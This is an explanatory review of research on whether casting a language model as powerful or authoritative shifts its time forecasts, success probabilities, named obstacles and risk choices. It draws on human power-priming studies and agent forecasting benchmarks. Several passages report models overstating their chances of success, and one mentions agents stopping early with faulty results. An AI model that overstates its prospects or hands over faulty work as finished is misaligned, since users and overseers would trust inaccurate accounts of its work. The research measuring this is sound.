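# Does framing a language model as powerful or authoritative change its risk and time estimates?

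## What is framing, and which estimates could it change?

A large language model produces text in reply to a prompt, which in most products consists of the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the user's request. Framing is wording in a prompt that describes the model's identity or status without changing the task. Many prompts cast the model as an expert, an executive or an engineer with permission to act alone. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful predict shorter completion times and pay less attention to obstacles, so framing a model as powerful might change its estimates in a similar way.

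Suppose a small company wants to move its customer database to a new server. It asks a model how long the move will take, how likely it is to succeed, what could go wrong, and whether to move everything tonight or copy the data in stages over a week. The company sends the same request three times, once with no system prompt, once with "You are a senior executive", and once with "You may approve spending and deploy without asking". The replies could differ on all four points. The estimated time might drop from three hours to one, and the estimated chance of success might rise from 70% to 90% (these numbers are invented). The model might also list fewer problems and switch its advice to moving everything tonight. No published experiment seems to have varied a model's power and measured its time estimates, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

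### Role labels, trait instructions and granted authority

"You are a senior executive" is a role label, a statement of occupation or rank. It doesn't specify how the model should behave or which decisions it may make, but it can still change the content of an answer. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and ran each task on eight models with and without the role. With the role, seven of the eight models wrote with more expert depth, in some cases by almost 20 percentage points. All eight got worse at following explicit instructions, such as those about length and format, by 17 to 30 points. The study did not measure time estimates or stated probabilities.

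A trait instruction describes temperament, such as "you are bold" or "you are cautious". Researchers who study risk-taking tend to write these instructions bluntly. One of the system prompts in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) includes the words "you lean toward the bolder option". *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares a "risk-seeking and bold" character, which decides quickly and accepts possible losses, with a "cautious and risk-averse" one. It also uses broad personality phrases, such as outgoing and assertive, that don't mention risk. The difference between broad and risk-specific wording matters because broad traits predict particular actions poorly. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, according to *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*.

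Granted authority is the set of decisions the model is actually allowed to make. It matters most for agents, meaning language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human input. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its running example uses the same model, tools and request at every level. When the user is an approver, the agent plans and works by itself and stops only when it hits a blocker, such as a missing password, or needs sign-off on a consequential step. When the user is an observer, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

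Much of this authority is set outside the prompt. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes one setting that turns off approval requests and others that limit which files and networks the agent can reach. An agent given the title of chief executive would still have to stop for approval if the developer had left those requests on. The third prompt in the database example therefore grants authority only if the company has connected the model to tools that can spend and deploy, and is otherwise just another description of the model's standing.

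Real prompts combine these kinds of framing. The system prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, contains a role label ("You are autonomous senior engineer"), something close to a trait ("Bias to action") and a grant of authority (to continue "without waiting for additional prompts at each step"). It also withholds authority to run destructive commands unless the user has requested or approved them. If deleting the whole passage changed the agent's time estimates, a developer couldn't tell which sentence had caused the change. OpenAI still gives this kind of advice for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a request is unclear, and OpenAI recommends giving it room to make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks.

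A persona, the character that a prompt asks a model to adopt, may likewise combine a role label with trait instructions, and the two can have different effects. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) compared brief prompts that assigned only an occupational role with longer ones that also described a matching personality. The added description raised scores for the practical and conventional types but lowered them for the artistic, social and enterprising types, the last of which includes managers. The scores measured how accurately the model answered questions, not how well it planned, but they are reason enough not to treat role labels and trait instructions as interchangeable.

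More basically, a result about one kind of framing does not carry over to another because the two can affect a model in different ways. An instruction to prefer the bolder option names the behaviour being measured, so a model that follows instructions will produce the effect. The word "executive" could produce the same effect only if the model had learned to associate executives with boldness and applied that association to the task. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of groups of models that make clinical decisions, cites a finding that fits this explanation. The persona effects that persist when the story changes come from descriptions whose words correspond to actions. In the cited work, the story around a task also explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did.

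Authority is different again because it can change the correct forecast. Suppose moving the database takes 10 minutes of work and getting a manager's approval takes another two hours. The correct forecast is 130 minutes if the model needs approval and 10 minutes if it doesn't. A model given authority can therefore forecast a much shorter time without being more optimistic.

### Four outcomes and their scores

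The time estimate is the simplest outcome to score, provided that someone then does the task. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents "How long will it take you to complete this task" and requested an answer in minutes. In a separate run, they gave the agent the same task with no time limit and measured how long it took. The forecast ratio is the predicted time divided by the actual time, so a forecast of 30 minutes for a task that takes 10 has a ratio of 3. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too long, and a ratio below 1 means it was too short.

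The geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* ratios and takes the *n*th root, suits these ratios better than the ordinary average. If one forecast is three times too long and another is three times too short, their ratios are 3 and 1/3. The ordinary average is 1.67, but the geometric mean is 1 because the errors are equal and opposite. This measures bias but not the size of the errors, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also replace each ratio below 1 with its reciprocal before averaging. The same two forecasts then average 3, which means they are typically off by a factor of three.

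A role could affect this measure in two ways without changing the model's optimism. First, it could change whose time the model estimates. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Fable 5's forecasts were about four times longer for a skilled human professional than for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times longer. A model in the role of an executive might well estimate a human team's time, which alone would raise its forecast. Second, the role could change the work itself, as the results of Ji and colleagues suggest, and therefore how long it takes. An experimenter therefore has to specify whose time the model should estimate and measure how long the task takes under each framing.

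Checking a model's stated probability of success takes many tasks, because any single task either succeeds or fails. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome happens. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. If a model states 80% for each of ten tasks and completes six, its overconfidence is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured overconfidence this way for three models on computer tasks, with each model stating its probability before taking any action. Overconfidence ranged from 13 to 41 points.

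A model's estimates can also depend on when it is asked. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for probabilities of success before, during and after coding tasks. One model's average estimate was 99% before the work began and 77% when it reviewed the finished work, while the true success rate was 22%. Anyone comparing two framings therefore has to ask for estimates at the same stage in both.

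A model can also become less overconfident without getting better at telling good prospects from bad. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to hunt for bugs before giving a probability, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points on work that failed and 11 points on work that passed. The Brier score helps here because it is calculated for each forecast separately and then averaged. Each forecast's score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. In the ten-task example, the average is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

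The obstacles a model names are harder to reduce to a number. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) provides one method. Students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project, and a rater sorted each thought into one of seven categories. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the project and 3% concerned problems that might arise. A second rater, working independently, agreed on 85.6% of the classifications. The same coding would work on a model's written plan, where it would measure attention to problems in general. The share of thoughts about problems is a safer measure than the count, since a longer reply will usually contain more thoughts of every kind.

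Another method uses cases where the experimenter already knows the danger. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) ran each case 16 times and reported the share of replies that identified and explained the correct risk. In the database example, the company might know that its last backup had failed. A model could list a dozen hazards and miss that one, so the two methods can give different results for the same reply.

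*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes risk-taking as a preference for uncertain outcomes with possible gains over "predictable but limited results", which is a workable basis for scoring the riskiness of the option a model chooses. Suppose the staged copy saves the company four hours of work for certain, while the overnight move has an even chance of saving eight hours or none. Both save four hours on average and differ only in spread. The score is the share of repeated runs in which the model picks the overnight move. The equal averages matter because, if the overnight move could save twenty hours instead of eight, picking it more often might simply be better judgement. The score should come from choices rather than self-description because, as *Consistent but Biased* notes, studies that compare models' self-reports with their behaviour find discrepancies between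 the two.

### Optimism about time and optimism about success

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, traced it to what people now call the inside view, an estimate built from the plan for the case at hand. A plan leaves out most of what can delay it. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The outside view ignores the plan and bases the estimate on how long similar projects took. In their account, adding a margin to an inside estimate seldom works as well, because the corrected figure stays too close to the original. Students studied by Buehler and colleagues expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a forecast ratio of 0.61. Even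 their estimates for a case where everything went badly averaged only 48.6 days.

People who are optimistic about how long a task will take are often optimistic about whether it will succeed. In a second study by Buehler and colleagues, students predicted that academic projects would take 5.8 days, but they needed 10.7. The students were 74% certain of finishing by their predicted date, but only 37% of the projects were done by then. Success in this study meant finishing on time, so the two errors were nearly the same. For a model asked to move a database, success usually means that the database works afterwards, however long the move took.

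A model can then be pessimistic about time and optimistic about success, as in the small example above, which has a forecast ratio of 3 and an overconfidence of 20 points. Recent measurements show a similar pattern. The agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested mostly overestimated how long they would take, while those that Suvarna and colleagues tested overstated their chances of success. The models and tasks were different, so these results do not establish that any one model makes both errors. One model could make both, though, because an agent that stops early with a faulty result will finish sooner than it forecast and fail the task.

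Now suppose that an executive role cut the 30-minute forecast to 15 minutes and raised the stated chance of success from 80% to 90%, but didn't change the actual results. The forecast ratio would improve from 3 to 1.5, but overconfidence would grow from 20 percentage points to 30.

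## Does power make people underestimate how long a task will take?

The idea that an executive role might shorten time estimates comes from research on people, mainly one paper. In *How Long Will It Take?*, Weick and Guinote (2010) ran four studies with students at the University of Kent. They defined power as the ability to influence and control other people's outcomes and resources. In each study, the students with more power predicted that they would finish sooner. But most of the samples were small, and later researchers have had trouble reproducing other effects of the method used in two of the studies.

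### Four studies of students

The coursework experiment came closest to giving people real power. Weick and Guinote asked 20 students for their views on a supposed plan to make future students take part in psychology projects. They told half of them that their opinions would count for 50% of the university's decision, and the rest that their opinions would not affect it. In a seemingly unrelated task, the students then predicted when they would finish a first draft of their next assignment, finish the final version and submit it. The power had nothing to do with the coursework, so they had no obvious reason to expect to finish earlier.

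Averaged over the three steps, the students with a say (the powerful group) expected to finish 4.93 days before the deadline and finished 2.47 days before it. The control group expected to finish 2.70 days early and finished 1.30 days early. The powerful group's error was therefore 2.46 days, 76% larger than the control group's 1.40 days. But the powerful group also finished more than a day earlier than the control group, and both groups ended up with about half the margin they had planned. Power increased these students' forecasting error in days, but not as a share of the planned margin.

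The formatting experiment is easier to interpret because everyone did the same task. It used recall priming, a method from Galinsky and colleagues' *From Power to Action* (2003), in which participants write about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Forty students did this, then predicted how long they would need to format some dictionary definitions to match a template. After Weick and Guinote removed two outliers, the students who had recalled power predicted 3.95 minutes on average and took 8.91. Those who had recalled powerlessness predicted 6.32 minutes and took 9.13. Dividing the average prediction by the average actual time gives forecast ratios of 0.44 and 0.69. The two groups worked at about the same speed and made similar numbers of mistakes, so the difference in ratios came from the predictions.

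In the scenario experiment, 64 students went through the same recall priming and then imagined four tasks: writing an essay, getting ready for an evening out, shopping for food and cooking a three-course meal. Half were first asked, following Buehler and colleagues, to recall how long such tasks had taken them before and to describe how they would do the tasks in light of that experience. Among the other half, students who had recalled power predicted shorter times than those who had recalled powerlessness. The instruction removed this difference by lengthening the predictions of students who had recalled power, while hardly changing those of the other students. The students didn't carry out the tasks, so this experiment cannot show whose predictions were more accurate.

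The last study surveyed students, with a final sample of 206. They rated their power in everyday relationships, using statements such as "I can get others to do what I want", and predicted when they would reach several stages of a coursework assignment. After the deadline, they reported when they had actually reached them. Sense of power had a correlation of .21 with underestimation, which means it accounts for about 4% of the variation in underestimation. It had almost no correlation (−.03) with the actual dates.

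### Why power might shorten a prediction

People who take the inside view, predicting from a plan, focus on reaching the goal. Weick and Guinote suggest that power strengthens this focus. In Guinote's earlier research, powerful people attended more to information that served their current goal and screened out the rest, while people without power spread their attention more widely. When predicting how long a task will take, powerful people could therefore overlook possible setbacks, the smaller steps within the task, and how long similar tasks took in the past.

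In the database example, suppose that copying the data takes 60 minutes, resetting permissions takes 20 and checking the result takes 30. There is also a one-in-four chance of a fault that adds 80 minutes, or 20 minutes on average. Someone who considers all of this predicts 130 minutes, while someone who thinks only about copying the data predicts 60. A planner who remembered that the last move took over two hours would correct the estimate even without thinking of the missing steps.

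However, Weick and Guinote point out that power also encourages abstract thinking, which could make time predictions shorter or longer. Someone who thinks abstractly may overlook steps in a task and predict too short a time, but may also see the task as a typical case and remember how long such tasks usually take.

The approach/inhibition theory of power, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set out in 2003, gives another reason why powerful people might overlook setbacks. As Weick and Guinote describe it, power makes people more interested in rewards and less apprehensive about threats. Weick and Guinote draw on both this theory and the narrowing of attention, which usually lead to the same prediction.

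The two explanations predict different results if someone asks a powerful person to list everything that could go wrong. If power focuses attention on the current goal, the list should be at least as long as anyone else's, because finding problems is now the goal. If power makes threats seem less important, the list should still be short. None of the four studies tested this.

Optimism is another possible cause. Anderson and Galinsky (2006) found that power made people judge risks more optimistically and take more of them. Powerful people might likewise predict short times because they expect things to go well. Weick and Guinote rejected this explanation based on their survey, in which students with a greater sense of power were more optimistic (a correlation of .35), but optimism was almost unrelated to underestimation (.05).

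That result counts against general optimism more than against optimism about a particular task. The questionnaire asked about outlook on life, with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best". A student could disagree with that statement and still feel sure of finishing an essay by Friday. Broad traits tend to predict particular behaviours poorly, so a weak correlation is not surprising.

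The evidence also doesn't fully rule out self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability, as an explanation. In the formatting experiment, the students who had recalled power rated their formatting skill at 5.68 out of 9, compared with 5.16 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and adjusting for the ratings barely changed the effect of power. But each student answered only one question about skill, and with a sample of 38, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. In the survey, self-efficacy correlated with underestimation at .19, nearly as strongly as power did. Self-efficacy was no longer a significant predictor after Weick and Guinote adjusted for sense of power, but power remained significant after they adjusted for optimism, self-efficacy and mood together.

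Mood also fails to explain why power shortens time estimates, although power probably does improve mood. In five studies with 1,042 participants, Leach and Weick found better moods under high power than in a medium-power or control condition. In the scenario experiment, however, mood did not help explain the students' time predictions.

### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments were too small to measure the effect precisely. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. With 10 in each, the difference has to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, because a modest difference reaches significance only when chance has inflated it.

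Weick and Guinote's results are consistent with this. The difference in predictions was 2.25 standard deviations in the coursework experiment, 1.57 in the formatting experiment and 0.57 in the scenario experiment. In the survey, the correlation between power and predicted finishing time was .20, equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect shrank each time the sample grew, but the studies also differed in how they varied or measured power, so sample size may not be the only reason for the decline.

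The only direct evidence for the attention explanation comes from the scenario experiment. If this explanation is right, power should have a smaller effect when people recall how long past tasks took. The test of that difference (an interaction) gave *p* = .050, at the usual threshold for significance. If recall made no difference to the effect of power, an interaction at least this large would occur in about one experiment in twenty.

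A stronger result would not settle the cause either. Among the students who recalled past times, predictions correlated strongly with those times (.93). When people base a prediction on a remembered duration, power can do little to change the prediction, whether it works through attention, optimism or something else. One finding does support the attention explanation. Recalling past times hardly changed the predictions of students who had recalled powerlessness, as we would expect if they were already taking past experience into account.

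It is also unclear whether power shortened the predictions or powerlessness lengthened them. The formatting and scenario experiments had no neutral group, so the 2.4-minute gap between the formatting predictions could have come from either group or both. Weick and Guinote acknowledge this problem, which is common. *Low Power Individuals in Social Power Research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared only high power with low power. In more than half of those, the researchers attributed the result to high power anyway.

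The coursework experiment had a control group, but those students were told that their opinions wouldn't count, which may have made them feel slightly powerless. Research on other outcomes doesn't settle whether such effects generally come from having power or lacking it. Galinsky and colleagues found that people who recalled having power were more inclined to act than both a powerless group and a control group, which suggests that high power mattered. In one experiment on confidence in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017), the control group scored roughly midway between the high-power and low-power groups.

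This uncertainty affects what to expect from a language model. If the effect comes from powerlessness rather than power, telling the model "You are a senior executive" might produce the same time estimate as giving it no role, while "You are a junior assistant" would produce a longer one.

### Later tests of power priming

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the four studies. The nearest check on the formatting and scenario experiments is how recall priming has performed in other research, where its record is poor.

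Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested whether recalling having power improves motor skill. The original experiments had found improvements of about 0.7 standard deviations in golf putting and darts. Cusack and colleagues repeated the golf task with 73 students, then with another 70 at a longer distance, and also ran online tests in which people traced a drawing as if in a mirror. Across 603 participants, the effect on motor skill was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

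Recall priming sometimes fails at an earlier stage because it doesn't make people feel powerful. In one of three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* (Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, 2023), 288 students completed the standard recall task online. On a seven-point scale, their average sense of power was 4.50 after recalling power, 4.64 after recalling powerlessness and 4.52 in the control group. In another sample, a word-completion task designed to bring power to mind also failed to make people feel powerful. The paper also cites a 2017 study by Heller and Ullrich in which recall priming failed despite an adequate sample.

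Imada and colleagues then asked for much more detail about the remembered event and reworded the questions to ask how powerful people felt at that moment. This time, recalling power raised the average rating of felt power to 4.77, against 4.37 in the control group, but recalling powerlessness still had no significant effect. Even this version did not change how much people worried about their reputation, which was the outcome being studied.

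Lammers and colleagues defend the method, arguing that it works when the memory comes easily. In one of their four experiments, they asked people for two or eight memories of having power or of being powerless. Among people asked for two, those who recalled power rated their confidence at 5.26 out of 7, compared with 4.09 for those who recalled powerlessness. Among people asked for eight, the ratings were 4.76 and 4.62. If this is right, some replications may have failed because participants struggled to think of an example. But in two of the four experiments, which measured disobedience and willingness to break a speed limit, power had no significant overall effect. Imada and colleagues also found that ease of recall did not change how well priming altered people's sense of power.

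Participants may also work out what the researcher expects and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. *The Problem of Demand Effects in Power Studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,632 people. Some wrote about having power, while others received real power to divide lottery tickets among five people. Participants were more likely to guess the hypothesis after the writing task. Power slightly increased how much risk people said they would take but had no significant effect on either of two choices with real stakes. This weakens the case that Anderson and Galinsky's findings on risk extend to actual behaviour.

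Lammers and colleagues reply that demand effects cannot fully explain the results. Writing about eight memories should make the purpose more obvious than writing about two, yet it produced the weaker effect. Weick and Guinote's formatting experiment is also partly protected against demand effects, because the students had to do the task and the experimenter did not know which memory they had recalled. Experimenters' expectations are a recognised concern, and Heerey and Gilder ran five power-priming experiments to investigate them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results*.

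Priming research has lost credibility. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews the best-known case, the claim that exposure to words about old age makes people walk more slowly. It concludes that researchers have largely abandoned this kind of work after large preregistered studies failed to reproduce past effects. This is only indirect evidence about recall priming, in which people think about power openly and at length.

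The closest later work on time predictions has mixed results. *The Planning Fallacy Put into Context* (Morrissey, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, reports experiments in which people made shorter predictions after a task they could control than after one they could not. But their predictions were unrelated to how much control they felt they had. Control over a task is different from power over other people, but the first result resembles Weick and Guinote's coursework experiment, in which people made shorter predictions after an unrelated experience of influence. The second result is harder to reconcile with recall priming and the survey, which both rely on how powerful people feel.

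Power may make people underestimate how long a task will take, but the evidence does not establish that it does. If the effect exists, it is probably much smaller than the first two experiments suggest.

### What would have to be true of a language model

A language model has no experience of power to recall, so a role label could shorten its estimates only through associations learned in training. The model might have learned them from plans written by people with power. Those people would have to give shorter estimates than others do for similar work, and the text would have to indicate their position. A small effect would be hard to learn this way because executives and junior staff usually write about different tasks.

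The model could also learn a stereotype. If enough stories and articles describe executives who set impossible deadlines, a model in that role might give short estimates even if real executives forecast as well as anyone else. This resembles a demand effect, which psychologists try to eliminate from their studies, in which people act as they think a powerful person would. Imitating the stereotype could be the main reason a model gives shorter estimates in a powerful role, so the failed replications in humans do not rule out the effect in models.

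In either case, the association with short estimates would have to be stronger than other associations the same words have. For example, "senior" also suggests experience, and an experienced planner may allow extra time for problems.

Weick and Guinote's explanation would apply to a language model only if the powerful role led the model to consider fewer setbacks, subtasks or comparisons with past work in its plan, and those omissions shortened its estimate. If the estimate fell while the plan stayed the same, the model would more likely be imitating how powerful people talk about time.

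## How accurate are models' estimates with no special role?

To tell whether an executive role changes a model's estimates, an experimenter needs to know how accurate they are without the role. Recent models usually overestimate both how long a task will take and how likely they are to succeed. The size of both errors varies widely between models, and a few models underestimate their chances of success.

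Most of the experiments include some framing. AgentTime ran its models inside Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's similar coding agent, and such products normally supply their own system prompt. One of the experiments on success told the model it was a software contractor. The results therefore describe models given ordinary working instructions, without a powerful or bold role.

### Forecasts of time

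AgentTime contains 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding whole programs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Each forecast came from a separate session, so forecasting could not affect the model's work on the task. Sol's forecasts were too high on 83% of tasks, Astra's on 66% and Fable's on 63%.

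| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Average forecast ratio | Typical error in either direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3 | 3.8 times | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 times | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 times | 0.89 |

All three models had the same median forecast, so Sol's error is larger mostly because it finishes sooner. Sol usually overestimates, so its average ratio (a geometric mean) is close to its typical error. Fable's typical forecast is off by a factor of 2.6, but its underestimates offset most of its overestimates in the average ratio. A role that shortened every forecast could correct much of Sol's error but little of Fable's.

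The slope in the last column shows whether forecasts keep pace with the length of the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko calculated it by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the times:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual time)

If one task takes ten times as long as another, its forecast on the line is 10^β times as long, where β is the slope. A slope of 1 means the forecast is also ten times as long, and a slope of 0 means every task gets the same forecast.

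The offset, α, sets the overall level of the forecasts. A model that always forecasts three times the actual time has a slope of 1 and an offset of log 3, so a slope of 1 doesn't mean that the forecasts are accurate. With any other slope, the ratio of forecast to actual time depends on the length of the task. For example, a model with a slope of 0.5 that forecasts 10 minutes for a 1-minute task will forecast 20 minutes for a 4-minute task (five times the actual time), 100 minutes for a 100-minute task (exactly right) and 200 minutes for a 400-minute task (half the actual time).

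The slopes for all three models are fairly close to 1. The 95% confidence intervals for Sol and Astra include 1, and Fable's ends at 0.99. Because Sol's slope is close to 1, its error is close to a factor of three whatever the length of the task. The true slopes may be slightly higher than the estimates, because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed each task only once per model, and random variation in those times flattens the fitted line.

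Older models did much worse on this measure. In a preliminary study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, and forecast beforehand how long each would take. Their slopes were 0.19 and 0.24, and both tended to forecast about an hour and a half. On average, Opus forecast 99 minutes and worked for 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and worked for 17.5. Opus's average forecast was closer because it worked for longer, but it had no real advantage in forecasting. On the tasks that it finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

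A role label could change the offset or the slope. If the role led the model to cut every forecast by the same percentage, the offset would fall and the slope would stay the same. If it led the model to overlook steps, forecasts would probably shrink more for long tasks, which tend to have more steps, and the slope would fall.

Considering more detail seems to lengthen some forecasts. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Sol and Opus 5 the task description alone, then added documentation, and then a workspace where the model could try things out. The extra information did not consistently make either model more accurate, and it made Sol's forecasts longer. Sol already tended to overestimate the time needed, so a role that narrowed its attention might improve its forecasts.

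Small changes in wording also affect forecasts. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko replaced "complete" with "finish", forecasts changed by 11% for Fable 5 and 7% for Sol. If a role changed forecasts by a similar amount, its effect would be hard to tell apart from that of a trivial rewording.

### Shorter tasks and smaller models

In an earlier AgentTime study, forecasts were further off for short tasks than for long ones. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found large errors on even shorter tasks. It covered 68 tasks that took a model between 1 and 90 seconds and could be done in a single reply, such as writing a haiku or fixing a bug. Forecasts averaged 7.0 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 4.4 times for GPT-4o.

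The paper bases its headline claim that models overestimate by four to seven times on those averages, but the claim does not hold for two of the four models studied. OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, both small open models, had median forecast ratios of 0.55 and 0.78, and their forecasts had no clear relationship to how long the tasks took.

Part of the overestimate may come from the prompt, which gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as example answers. Both are longer than most of the tasks took, and a model's estimates may stay close to the examples in its prompt. The AgentTime prompt contained no examples.

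GPT-5's forecasts became more accurate when it reasoned for longer. Its median ratio was 7.8 at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the model taking longer to work, which brought its actual time closer to what it was already forecasting. A role that makes a model write longer answers could have the same effect.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly always right about randomly chosen pairs, where the times often differed by a factor of two or more. The next test used 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder was actually quicker. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2, which suggests that it judges time by difficulty. That rule is usually sensible, and in some of the 11 pairs the times differed by less than a second, so the result is better evidence of how GPT-5 makes its estimates than of how often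 they mislead.

A likely reason for all these errors is that a model cannot observe its own speed. Its training text contains plenty of information about how long tasks take people, but a model's speed depends on the machine running it, which the prompt does not identify. The same 200 tokens (word fragments) of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that models depend on clues when they estimate time already spent. They asked each model how long it had worked on each of 23 finished tasks. When timestamps were visible, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. A model that has not started a task has no such clues.

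Feedback on past errors might make models' estimates more accurate. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. However, there were only five tasks before the feedback and five different ones after it, so part of the improvement may be because the later tasks were easier to forecast.

### The reverse of the planning fallacy

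People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, an error called the planning fallacy. Apart from the small open models, the models tested so far overestimate their working time instead. The average forecast ratios in AgentTime run from 1.3 to 3, compared with 0.61 for the thesis students in Buehler and colleagues' research.

A framing that makes people less accurate could therefore make some models more accurate. In Weick and Guinote's formatting experiment, students who had recalled having power predicted times about 37% shorter than students who had recalled being powerless. If a role shortened models' forecasts by the same proportion, Sol's average ratio would fall from 3 to 1.9, a clear improvement, while Fable's would fall from 1.3 to 0.8, making its forecasts too short.

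An older benchmark's test for the planning fallacy does not contradict these findings, because it does not compare models' estimates with true completion times. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models of the time for 30 biases, using invented decisions by managers. They considered it infeasible to obtain those times, so they tested whether a model changes the time it allocates to a project after learning that past projects overran.

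This benchmark measures whether a model updates its estimate, but not whether the estimate is too short. Suppose a project will take 20 weeks. A model that raises its allocation from 10 weeks to 12 because of past overruns is still far too optimistic. Another model might ignore the overruns but allocate 30 weeks, which is more than enough. The benchmark is mainly of historical interest now that researchers have timed models on real tasks.

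### Predictions of success

Models are much more optimistic about whether they will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this in three coding experiments. In the first, they showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short programming problems and asked each model how likely it was to solve each problem in one attempt. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the models could not work out the solution first.

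Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, even though the prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine contracts, one after another, and could accept or decline each. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before deciding on the next. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that a model had a 50% chance of solving any given one. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one that predicted its success perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

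After eight contracts, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had become less overconfident, declined more contracts, and earned much more money. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

Overconfidence was expensive because it made contracts look more profitable than they were. If a model estimates its probability of success as *p*, its expected earnings are *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars. An estimate of 70% implies expected earnings of 40 cents, but if the true probability is 50%, the contract earns nothing on average. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own stated probabilities, with some aversion to risk. A role that raised a model's confidence could therefore lead it to accept more risky work even if its attitude to risk stayed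 the same.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on up to 500 real software issues and gave a new probability of success after every step. All were overconfident. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more so. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

Kaddour and colleagues give the clearest figures for the size of the error. They used 100 difficult software tasks and had a separate copy of the same model judge the chance of success at each stage. Before the work began, this copy could read the existing code but not run it. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, with negative numbers for underconfidence.

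| Model | Actual success rate | Before starting | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 32 | 28 | 12 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 65 | 58 | 45 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 31 | 10 | −10 | 34 |

Claude Opus 4.5 is the exception, because three-quarters of the way through a task it put the chance of success at only 17%. This doubt didn't reflect better judgement, since its estimates fell more on tasks that went on to succeed (46 percentage points on average) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Once the work was finished, it was overconfident again.

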